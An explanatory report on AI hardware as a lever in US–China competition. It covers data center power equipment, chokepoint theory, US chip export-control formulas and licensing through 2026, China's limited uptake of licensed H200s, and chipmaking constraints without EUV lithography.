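# Chips, Transformers and Grid Equipment as Levers in the US–China Competition over AI

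## What an AI data center is built from, and what makes a supply a chokepoint

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with heavy electrical and cooling equipment around them. Only a handful of firms can make the most advanced of this hardware. The United States and its allies dominate production of the chips, the memory and the machines that make both, and since 2022 the US government has limited which of these China can buy. China is the world's largest producer of the electrical equipment that powers data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*. It also refines many of the minerals used to make the hardware. Each government therefore has some power to slow the other's AI by withholding goods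 or refusing to buy them, though how much depends on the good.

### From the grid to the chip

Stargate Abilene is a data center in Texas for the AI company OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that the site will need about as much electricity as the population of Seattle and will cost $32 billion, including construction and computing equipment. The site starts on its own gas-fired generators and connects to the grid as it grows. Many large sites use both.

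Grid power arrives at 110 kilovolts or more, far too high for computers. *The Anatomy of AI Power* describes the equipment between the grid and the racks. In an on-site substation, a large power transformer lowers the voltage to between 11 and 35 kilovolts. These transformers are custom-built and rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), roughly the megawatts they can carry. Switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, then routes the current and isolates a faulty circuit before the fault spreads. The next stage is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that, in an outage, carries the whole load for the few seconds that diesel or gas generators need to start. The computer halls run on alternating current at 415 or 480 volts, and the racks on direct current at 48 to 54 volts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*.

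Nvidia's NVL72, an industry-standard rack, or cabinet of servers, is a little over two meters tall and holds 72 AI chips. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projects another fourfold rise by 2027. Cooling and other overheads take a large share of this electricity. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of it reaches the chips. A shortage of transformers or switchgear therefore affects a data center more than the power rating of its chips would suggest.

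An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply data fast enough to keep the die working. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan, and joins die and memory in a single package. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies HBM as the most expensive component and perhaps the tightest limit on output in late 2025. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the extremely fine circuits on the most advanced dies.

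During training, the chips must exchange data constantly. Copper cables are sufficient over short distances. Between racks, the data travels as light through glass fiber, and a small module at each end converts between electrical signals and light.

| Part | What it does | Some leading makers |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | Lowers grid voltage for the site | Hitachi Energy (Switzerland, Japanese-owned), Siemens Energy (Germany), HD Hyundai Electric (South Korea), TBEA (China) |
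| Switchgear | Routes current, isolates faults | Schneider Electric (France), ABB (Switzerland), Eaton (Ireland and US) |
| Backup batteries | Bridge the gap until generators start | UPS systems: Vertiv (US), Schneider Electric, Eaton; lithium cells: CATL and BYD (China), Samsung SDI (South Korea) |
| Servers and racks | House, power and cool the chips | Foxconn and Quanta (Taiwan), Dell and Supermicro (US) |
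| Logic die | Does the arithmetic | TSMC (Taiwan), for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD (US); SMIC (China), for Huawei |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the die | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Optical links | Carry data between racks | Innolight and Eoptolink (China), Coherent and Lumentum (US) |

Counting only final suppliers will usually make a supply look more diverse than it is. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) from an American company may contain Chinese battery cells, and Enlit, a power-industry outlet, reports an IEA warning that some power technologies depend on critical inputs from a few producers, "notably China".

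### Counting computing power

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip from 2022, instead of counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the world had about 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. For most of the underlying estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom.

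US export rules use a similar measure, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Chips rank in mostly the same order on both measures, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long.

Both describe theoretical arithmetic performance, leaving out memory, connections between chips, and software. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls Nvidia's H200 "essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100 chip". The H200 counts as one H100e, although it does better on work that has to wait for memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that adds memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, measured this way, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Decoder's *Nvidia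 sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that, in a standard industry speed test, Nvidia got 2.7 times the performance out of the same hardware through better code alone.

Two countries with equal totals of H100-equivalents (H100e) may be able to do quite different amounts of AI work, and a restriction on memory can hurt a country even if its total barely changes. The measure also counts every delivered chip in full, including those sitting unused in a warehouse until a power transformer arrives.

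### Four conditions for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that withholding it stops or delays everyone downstream. Plenty of goods are scarce, or come from abroad, without being anything of the kind. Four conditions separate the cases:

1. Few firms make the good, and they sit in one country or in a few that act together.
2. Buyers have no close substitute, such as an older model or a larger number of weaker units.
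3. A replacement source takes a long time to build.
4. The government that orders a cutoff can enforce it, including against foreign sellers and middlemen.

Much of the thinking about chokepoints goes back to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). *Weaponized Interdependence* argues that global networks of money, information and goods tend to concentrate on a few hubs, creating lasting imbalances of power between states. A state with authority over a hub and suitable domestic institutions can use the hub to spy on others (the "panopticon effect") or to shut them out (the "chokepoint effect").

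Their cases show why enforcement should be a separate condition. SWIFT, a Belgian-based cooperative, carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could make it hand over data and exclude a country. The United States also had the internet's hubs, with jurisdiction over the biggest platforms and a large share of the world's traffic. It could collect information from them, but Farrell and Newman conclude that it could not use them to exclude another country, because it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to do so.

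The theory fits some of the hardware in the table better than the rest. Farrell and Newman exempt commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. ASML's position in EUV lithography looks like a hub. Companies on several continents build transformers, so transformers look more like the exempted commodities, though the resemblance weakens if only manufacturers with spare capacity are counted. Banks joined SWIFT partly because other banks already had, but transformer purchases have no such network effect. Concentration in manufacturing depends on know-how, scale and cost, and a rival with enough money and time can challenge all three.

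Published lead times often don't show how long it would take to replace a supplier. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary, gives the agency's lead times as two to three years for transformers, five for gas turbines and one to two for high-end memory, but these are waits at existing factories. Building a new supplier may take less time than the wait if the component is simple, and far more if it is an EUV machine. When every factory is full, losing even a supplier with a modest market share hurts, because the others cannot replace its output. The same summary describes manufacturers as cautious about adding capacity.

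Enforcement is the least certain condition for chips. A government can restrict their sale, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the American controls also assume the government can check who uses a chip afterwards, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power over a network. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. A transformer that weighs hundreds of tons is much harder to smuggle than a chip, and it cannot be rented over a network.

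### Denial, protection and bargaining

Governments pull these levers for different ends, and a measure that works for one end can fail at another.

Denial aims to leave a rival with less. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes US chip controls as restricting China's supply of computing power while industrial policy at home enlarges America's, with the aim of widening the gap between the two. The usual instrument is an export control, a legal requirement to obtain a license before sending specified goods, software or know-how abroad. A denial policy succeeds if the rival's AI falls behind, even if the rival doesn't otherwise change its conduct.

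To protect itself, a government may restrict what its own companies can import because it fears sabotage through foreign equipment or a future cutoff by the supplier. Domestic buyers lose a source immediately, in exchange for safety against sabotage or a cutoff that may never happen. US restrictions on Chinese grid equipment are an example.

In bargaining, a country trades access to a supply for concessions. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage over others". For the threat to work, the target has to believe that the cutoff will come if it refuses and will end if it agrees.

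Bargaining requires a government to restore supply in return for concessions, which conflicts with denial. A government that thinks advanced chips decide the AI race should not sell them for a trade concession, and if it does, the other side has reason to doubt how much it cared about denial. Each use of a chokepoint also encourages the target to look for alternatives. Farrell and Newman note that Britain held a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of world trade before the First World War, and that Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. A government that wants to bargain therefore has reason to threaten a cutoff more often than it imposes one. Denial only works if supply is actually cut, so what matters there is how many years the lead lasts.

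### How an American export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on most commercial technology. An exporter first classifies the product on the agency's control list. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The exporter then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If that combination requires a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy before it grants the license, grants it with conditions or refuses it.

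How much a license requirement restricts exports therefore depends largely on the review policy that BIS attaches to it. BIS approves almost no applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve many under case-by-case review. The government can switch between the two without a new law, so it can use licensing to bargain as well as to block exports. It can also change a rule's effect a great deal while leaving the text nearly the same. In April 2025 Washington extended its controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year.

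The foreign direct product rule extends US export licensing to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Ordinary export law covers only goods that leave the United States and American-made goods resold from a third country, so it does not cover an AI chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and nearly every chip designer uses American software. Under the rule, a Taiwanese company therefore needs a US license to sell a covered chip to a Chinese customer. BIS used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and wrote one for advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022.

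The rule has force because foreign manufacturers cannot easily replace American tools and could lose American customers. If they could replace the tools, the rule would have less practical effect even if its text stayed the same. The United States has also needed help from other governments, such as the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports. Farrell and Newman describe this situation in their work on hubs under several jurisdictions, where the states involved have to act together to keep supplies from getting through.

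### What a cutoff costs, in a small example

Suppose a country installs 100 transformers a month and imports 60 of them from a rival, which stops selling. The country has 120 in storage. Other suppliers can eventually make up the 60 a month, but only after 12 months, and until then they add nothing. Over the year the country misses 60 × 12 = 720 transformers, draws 120 from storage and ends up 600 short, or six months of normal installation. In general:

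shortfall = (monthly imports from the rival × months to replace them) − stockpile

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Case | Shortfall (transformers) |
|---|---|
| Base case | 600 |
| Stockpile doubled to 240 | 480 |
| Replacement takes 6 months | 240 |
| Rival supplies only 20 a month | 120 |
| Replacement builds up evenly over the 12 months | 240 |

News reports tend to quote import share, but that number is little use for identifying a chokepoint without the replacement time. The pace at which new supply arrives matters too. In the last row, it arrives gradually rather than all at the end, which cuts the shortfall by more than half with the same share, stockpile and deadline.

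The price of a withheld transformer is a poor measure of the financial harm. Abilene's $32 billion, spread over a planned 1.2 gigawatts, comes to about $2.7 billion per 100 megawatts, which is roughly what one large transformer can serve. If that much building and equipment stood idle, and capital cost 10 percent a year, each month of delay would cost about $22 million in financing alone. A developer who foresees the shortage can reduce that loss by ordering chips later or sending them to another site. AI companies can also outbid other customers for transformers. In that case, the shortage of 600 transformers would mostly affect housing estates and factories, and the cutoff would hurt the country with little effect on its AI.

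In the base case, the seller also loses 720 sales in the first year, which is more than the buyer's net shortfall. Even after month 12, when the buyer has its new suppliers, the seller keeps losing 60 sales a month unless it finds other customers.

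## US limits on selling AI chips to China

BIS decides largely by formula which AI chips need a license for China, so a designer can work out a chip's status before anyone makes it. Nvidia has several times built a chip for China that scored just under the limit. BIS has then responded by changing the formula or by requiring a license for the chip anyway.

### The formula

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

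TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second at the chip's theoretical peak. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Because that counts as two operations, the formula includes a factor of 2. The speeds on data sheets already include this factor. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

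Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that rate applies only when half of the numbers in one input are zeros, which the chip can skip. BIS counts the ordinary ("dense") rate, which is half as high. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. Without it, a manufacturer could split a big chip into small ones, each under the TPP limit, and leave the customer to wire them together. If Nvidia split the H100 into eight equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,979, far below the main limit of 4,800, but the same density as the whole chip, so it would still need a license. But the density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so ten pieces, at 1,583 each, would avoid the test.

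Since October 2023, a data center chip has fallen into the upper category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. License applications to export these chips to China have normally faced a presumption of denial. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips with either a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. Exporters could ship these weaker chips if they notified BIS beforehand and the agency did not object.

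| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Logic die (mm²) | 814 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 3,350 | 4,800 | 4,000 |
| Category under the 2023 formula | Upper | Upper | Neither |

The table's die area for the H20 is based on the usual assumption among analysts that Nvidia used the full-size H100 die with most of its arithmetic units switched off.

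The H100 and H200 score more than three times the main limit. The H20 meets neither of the two tests for the lower category, because its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400 and its density is 0.3 short of 3.2. Its large die keeps the density down. With the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimeters, its density would have exceeded 3.2.

To comply with the 2023 limits, Nvidia made the H20 about 85 percent slower at arithmetic than the H100, but the H20 moves data to and from memory faster. A chatbot writing an answer has to read much of the model from memory for every word or fragment of a word, so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 was therefore poor for training large models but good for running them, and the 2023 formula did not account for memory speed.

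### How the limits moved

Under the first version of the rule, in October 2022, a chip needed a license if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600. Nvidia cut the data rate to 400, kept the computing speed the same and sold the result in China as the A800. Its H800 was an H100 with the same kind of cut.

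A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) ended those sales by dropping the data-exchange test and adopting the thresholds above. It also extended the license requirement to more countries and to foreign branches of companies based in China. The bureau said it aimed to deny China technology for modernizing its military. The new limit also covered the RTX 4090, a video game graphics card with a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia responded with two products for China, the 4090 D graphics card, with a TPP of about 4,700, and the H20 chip for data centers.

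In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which covered most of the rest of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely. Most other countries were each capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though trusted companies had ways to get more. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It had already turned its attention to the H20 chip.

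The H20 still met none of the published thresholds, but in April 2025 the government restricted it by letter, telling Nvidia that any chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth now needed a license for China. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company this way without publishing a rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The ban lasted about three months before the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek, Wccftech reported. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

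On December 8, 2025, President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and faster memory. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collects its share through an import tariff. A presidential proclamation imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips on January 14, 2026, a day after BIS released its new licensing rule (Mayer Brown, 2026). Nvidia ships the chips from Taiwan to the United States, pays the tariff and then sends them on to China.

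### The January 2026 conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps the license requirement but changes how officials review applications. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, just under both limits, so the bureau seems to have set them to fit that chip. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so license applications for it still face a presumption of denial.

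Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments that go straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so sellers almost have to send the chips through American customs and pay the tariff. The testing condition has the same effect, because an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check a sample from each shipment on American soil and confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

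The cap on volume can still allow large exports. For each model, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Because the count runs from the model's launch to the date of the application, a model that has sold well at home for two years starts with a large allowance. Every two further chips sold in the United States add one for China. A model made only for China gets no allowance because it has no US sales, so for the chips it covers, the rule removes the reason to design another China-only model like the H20.

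Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for their advanced chips, and that they will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This is hard to check. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so if those lines are full, making an extra H200 would probably displace another chip. The capacity clause does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which may well be scarcer than foundry capacity. A memory shortage would count only if it delayed an American order.

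The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must obtain and submit a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which a data center operator uses to find out who is using its machines. It must also list every intended remote user that is based in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or that has a parent company there. Military users may not have access, even remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's approval to share model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with anyone the license does not name. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, this condition would stop it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s.

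Most of these obligations depend on what a Chinese buyer tells an American seller. BIS promises to confirm the relevant claims "using any methods it deems appropriate", but does not say what they are.

### What Beijing let in

Under these terms, BIS approved many more chips than China has accepted. The licensing figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which released data that the government normally has to keep confidential. The other numbers below come from news reports based on unnamed sources.

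| Stage | H200s and similar chips |
|---|---|
| Companies sought US approval, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| BIS approved in the same months | 879,000 |
| Chinese officials were prepared to admit, as of July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 |
| Several big internet companies had received | About 10,000 each |

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the approved chips equal about 5 percent of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the requested chips equal about 20 percent.

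Deliveries started late. In May, the United States had cleared about ten buyers, but no chips had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who runs BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Exports were slow although Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In August, China admitted a first batch for ByteDance and Tencent but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

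AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) shows that many of the chips ended up in Hong Kong. BIS has treated the city as part of China since 2020, while Chinese officials can count a chip there as outside the mainland, so storing chips there may satisfy both governments. Sending them to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would not satisfy the US, because the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

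Nvidia's accounts suggest that sales were higher than Kessler's testimony implied, though still small. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 H200s. The reported 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth $18 billion at the same price, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of them as sold in that quarter. It may have sold them earlier or not yet recorded the sale, or the figure of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high.

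Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. But Chinese officials held back. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says they refused because they wanted to build demand for China's own chip industry. Officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training models but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. China would thus import the H200 for the work its own chips do worst and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

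Offering the H200 therefore gives the US little bargaining power. The Trump administration relaxed its policy after trade talks with China, but this is a concession only if China wants the chips. Chinese officials have let in a small part of what was on offer and can still ask for more.

### Licensing in December 2026

On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had also stopped shipping licensed H200-generation products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Chief executive Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, after allegations about his relationship with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. After Trump intervened, Huang had his job back by the end of the month and faced questioning in both houses of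 Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Hassett Defends Trump’s Nvidia Intervention Ahead of Huang Hearings* (2026).

Licensing continues on paper. In November, the Commerce Department defended its H200 approvals by pointing to the January rule and its security requirements. After a separate November 16 rule on overseas data centers that serve Chinese customers, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But on November 29, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said he expected tighter controls if an inquiry confirmed that restricted chips had reached China, and stricter procedures for selling the next generation in any case, Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026)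 reports. In its *TIMELINE*, the consumer group Public Citizen blames the Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick for the smuggling affair.

Many members of Congress want to take some of the decision away from the department. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), the bill would require the administration to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, much as it does for arms sales. Congress would then have 30 days to block a license by joint resolution. The committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. Forkast reported in July that the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted 18 to 9 to advance an annual defense bill containing chip export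 measures, and that Huang opposed the Overwatch Act as harmful to American companies. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to block a license over his objection.

Mast's disclosure has added to the pressure. The approved buyers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Together they account for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips, or 31 percent, based on figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had conducted any serious security review. He referred to chips "sent to China", but the data cover approvals, and most of those chips had probably not arrived. The January rule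 defines military users separately from the Pentagon's list, so a listed company can still qualify for a license. It is fair to question whether it should, since the rule relies on buyers to keep military users off their machines.

### The case for selling, and what sales have shown

Huang has argued for years that the United States should compete for the Chinese market, and in April 2026 he called conceding it "a disservice to our country". He and his supporters expect sales to pay for American research, take business from Huawei and keep Chinese developers using American technology.

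Money from China has mattered little to Nvidia so far. The $2.4 billion would have been about 4 percent of the company's $57 billion revenue in the same quarter of 2025, and the company has grown since. Kress told investors that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect revenue from the November restrictions. When Nvidia can sell everything that TSMC makes for it, a sale to China mostly changes who gets the chip. The money would matter more if China opened its market fully. At $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the license requests would bring in about $100 billion, and American buyers might not want that many of an older model.

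As the White House's lead adviser on AI, David Sacks argued that selling advanced American chips to China discourages Chinese competitors such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up. At a House hearing in January, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this a "fantasy" (BusinessWorld, *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*) and warned that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernization (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). McGuire replies that Huawei cannot make enough good chips to meet Chinese demand, so Nvidia's chips add to Huawei's instead of replacing them. In a letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar (2025) objected to giving China "potentially millions of chips" that were generations beyond what it could make itself.

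The main question is whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to it. Suppose Chinese companies want computing power equal to 1,000 chips and domestic factories can supply 300. If Nvidia sells them 400, China has 700 instead of 300, and Huawei and its peers still sell all they make. Nvidia would take business from them only if it sold more than 700. Prices in China suggest such a shortage, since a server would be unlikely to triple in price within a year if domestic chips could satisfy the same buyers.

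Sacks could answer that Huawei will invest less now if it expects to lose customers later, which might be right if the Chinese government let companies buy the chips they wanted. It has not done so for either the H20 or the H200. Chinese officials decide how many H200s come in, and they have steered companies towards domestic chips for running models, where most of the future demand may lie. Huawei can plan on that demand whatever Washington licenses. After the H20 ban ended in 2025, officials discouraged companies from buying that chip too, and Nvidia's H20 revenue in the quarter to October was only about $50 million.

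The claim about developers is stronger. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving a large project to Huawei's equivalent takes time and often reduces performance. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Chinese officials may still block these orders, as they blocked most of the H200s. Even so, three of China's largest AI developers were ready to spend many times Nvidia's quarterly H200 revenue to stay on Nvidia's platform without the H200. If the goal is dependence on Nvidia's software, cards below the limit may achieve it while giving China less computing power per chip.

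The critics' main fear has not come true on a large scale either, at least through licensed sales. Chinese factories can't yet match the H200, but 80,000 of them would be less than half a percent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Chinese import policy has kept the number down at least as much as the American conditions have, and Chinese officials could change that policy faster than Congress could pass a law. If they did, around 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could quickly be trucked to the mainland.

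## US limits on the machines and memory needed to make AI chips

Most of the approved H200s are still outside mainland China, so Chinese AI companies depend on domestic chips for any computing power they cannot get by smuggling chips in or renting them abroad. The biggest domestic supplier is Huawei, which designs the Ascend series of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of logic wafers from TSMC through an intermediary. Huawei now relies much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

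SMIC cannot buy the machines that print the densest circuits, and since the end of 2024 Huawei has had no legal way to import high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei can finish only as many chips as its supply of logic dies or memory allows, whichever is scarcer.

### Fine circuits without EUV

A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate, the mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A standard formula in optics gives the narrowest line it can print:

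narrowest line = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers and hold a film of water under the lens. This technique, called immersion lithography, raises the aperture to 1.35, so the limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers, and with an aperture of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nanometers.

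The finest wires on a "7 nanometer" chip are about 20 nanometers wide. (The names of chip generations stopped matching any real dimension long ago.) An EUV machine can print these wires in one pass, but a chipmaker using a DUV machine has to build up the pattern in several steps, a technique called multipatterning. One way is to divide the pattern among several masks and expose them in turn. Another is to print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the originals, which leaves two lines in place of each one. Doing this twice gives four lines for each original, though cutting them to length takes further exposures.

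Each added pass takes machine time and can go wrong. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers and every pass succeeds 98 percent of the time. About 82 percent of chips survive with one EUV pass per layer, but only 55 percent survive with three DUV passes per layer, and each DUV machine finishes a third as many layers a day as it would with single passes. TrendForce (2025) identifies misalignment between passes as a main source of defects. It also cites investor reports forecasting that SMIC's 5 nanometer wafers could cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 33 percent. SMIC does not publish its yields. At those extremes, a working SMIC chip would cost about 3.6 times as much as a TSMC chip of the same size if TSMC's yield were 80 percent.

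Large dies suffer most. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies intact. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters each, down from about 665 in its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei probably gave up silicon area in each chip to get more working chips from SMIC. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

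SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead through 2030, because SMIC would need still more DUV passes to increase density much further.

### What ASML may still sell and service

ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). In 2018, four years before imposing its broad chip controls, the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block such sales. In 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied this (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026).

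The limits on DUV machines are looser. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Dutch and American restrictions have since blocked sales to China of many of the better models and barred particular factories, including SMIC's advanced ones, from buying new immersion machines. Other Chinese factories can still import an older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, under Dutch controls. The restrictions slow advanced production only if these machines stay in the factories they were meant for.

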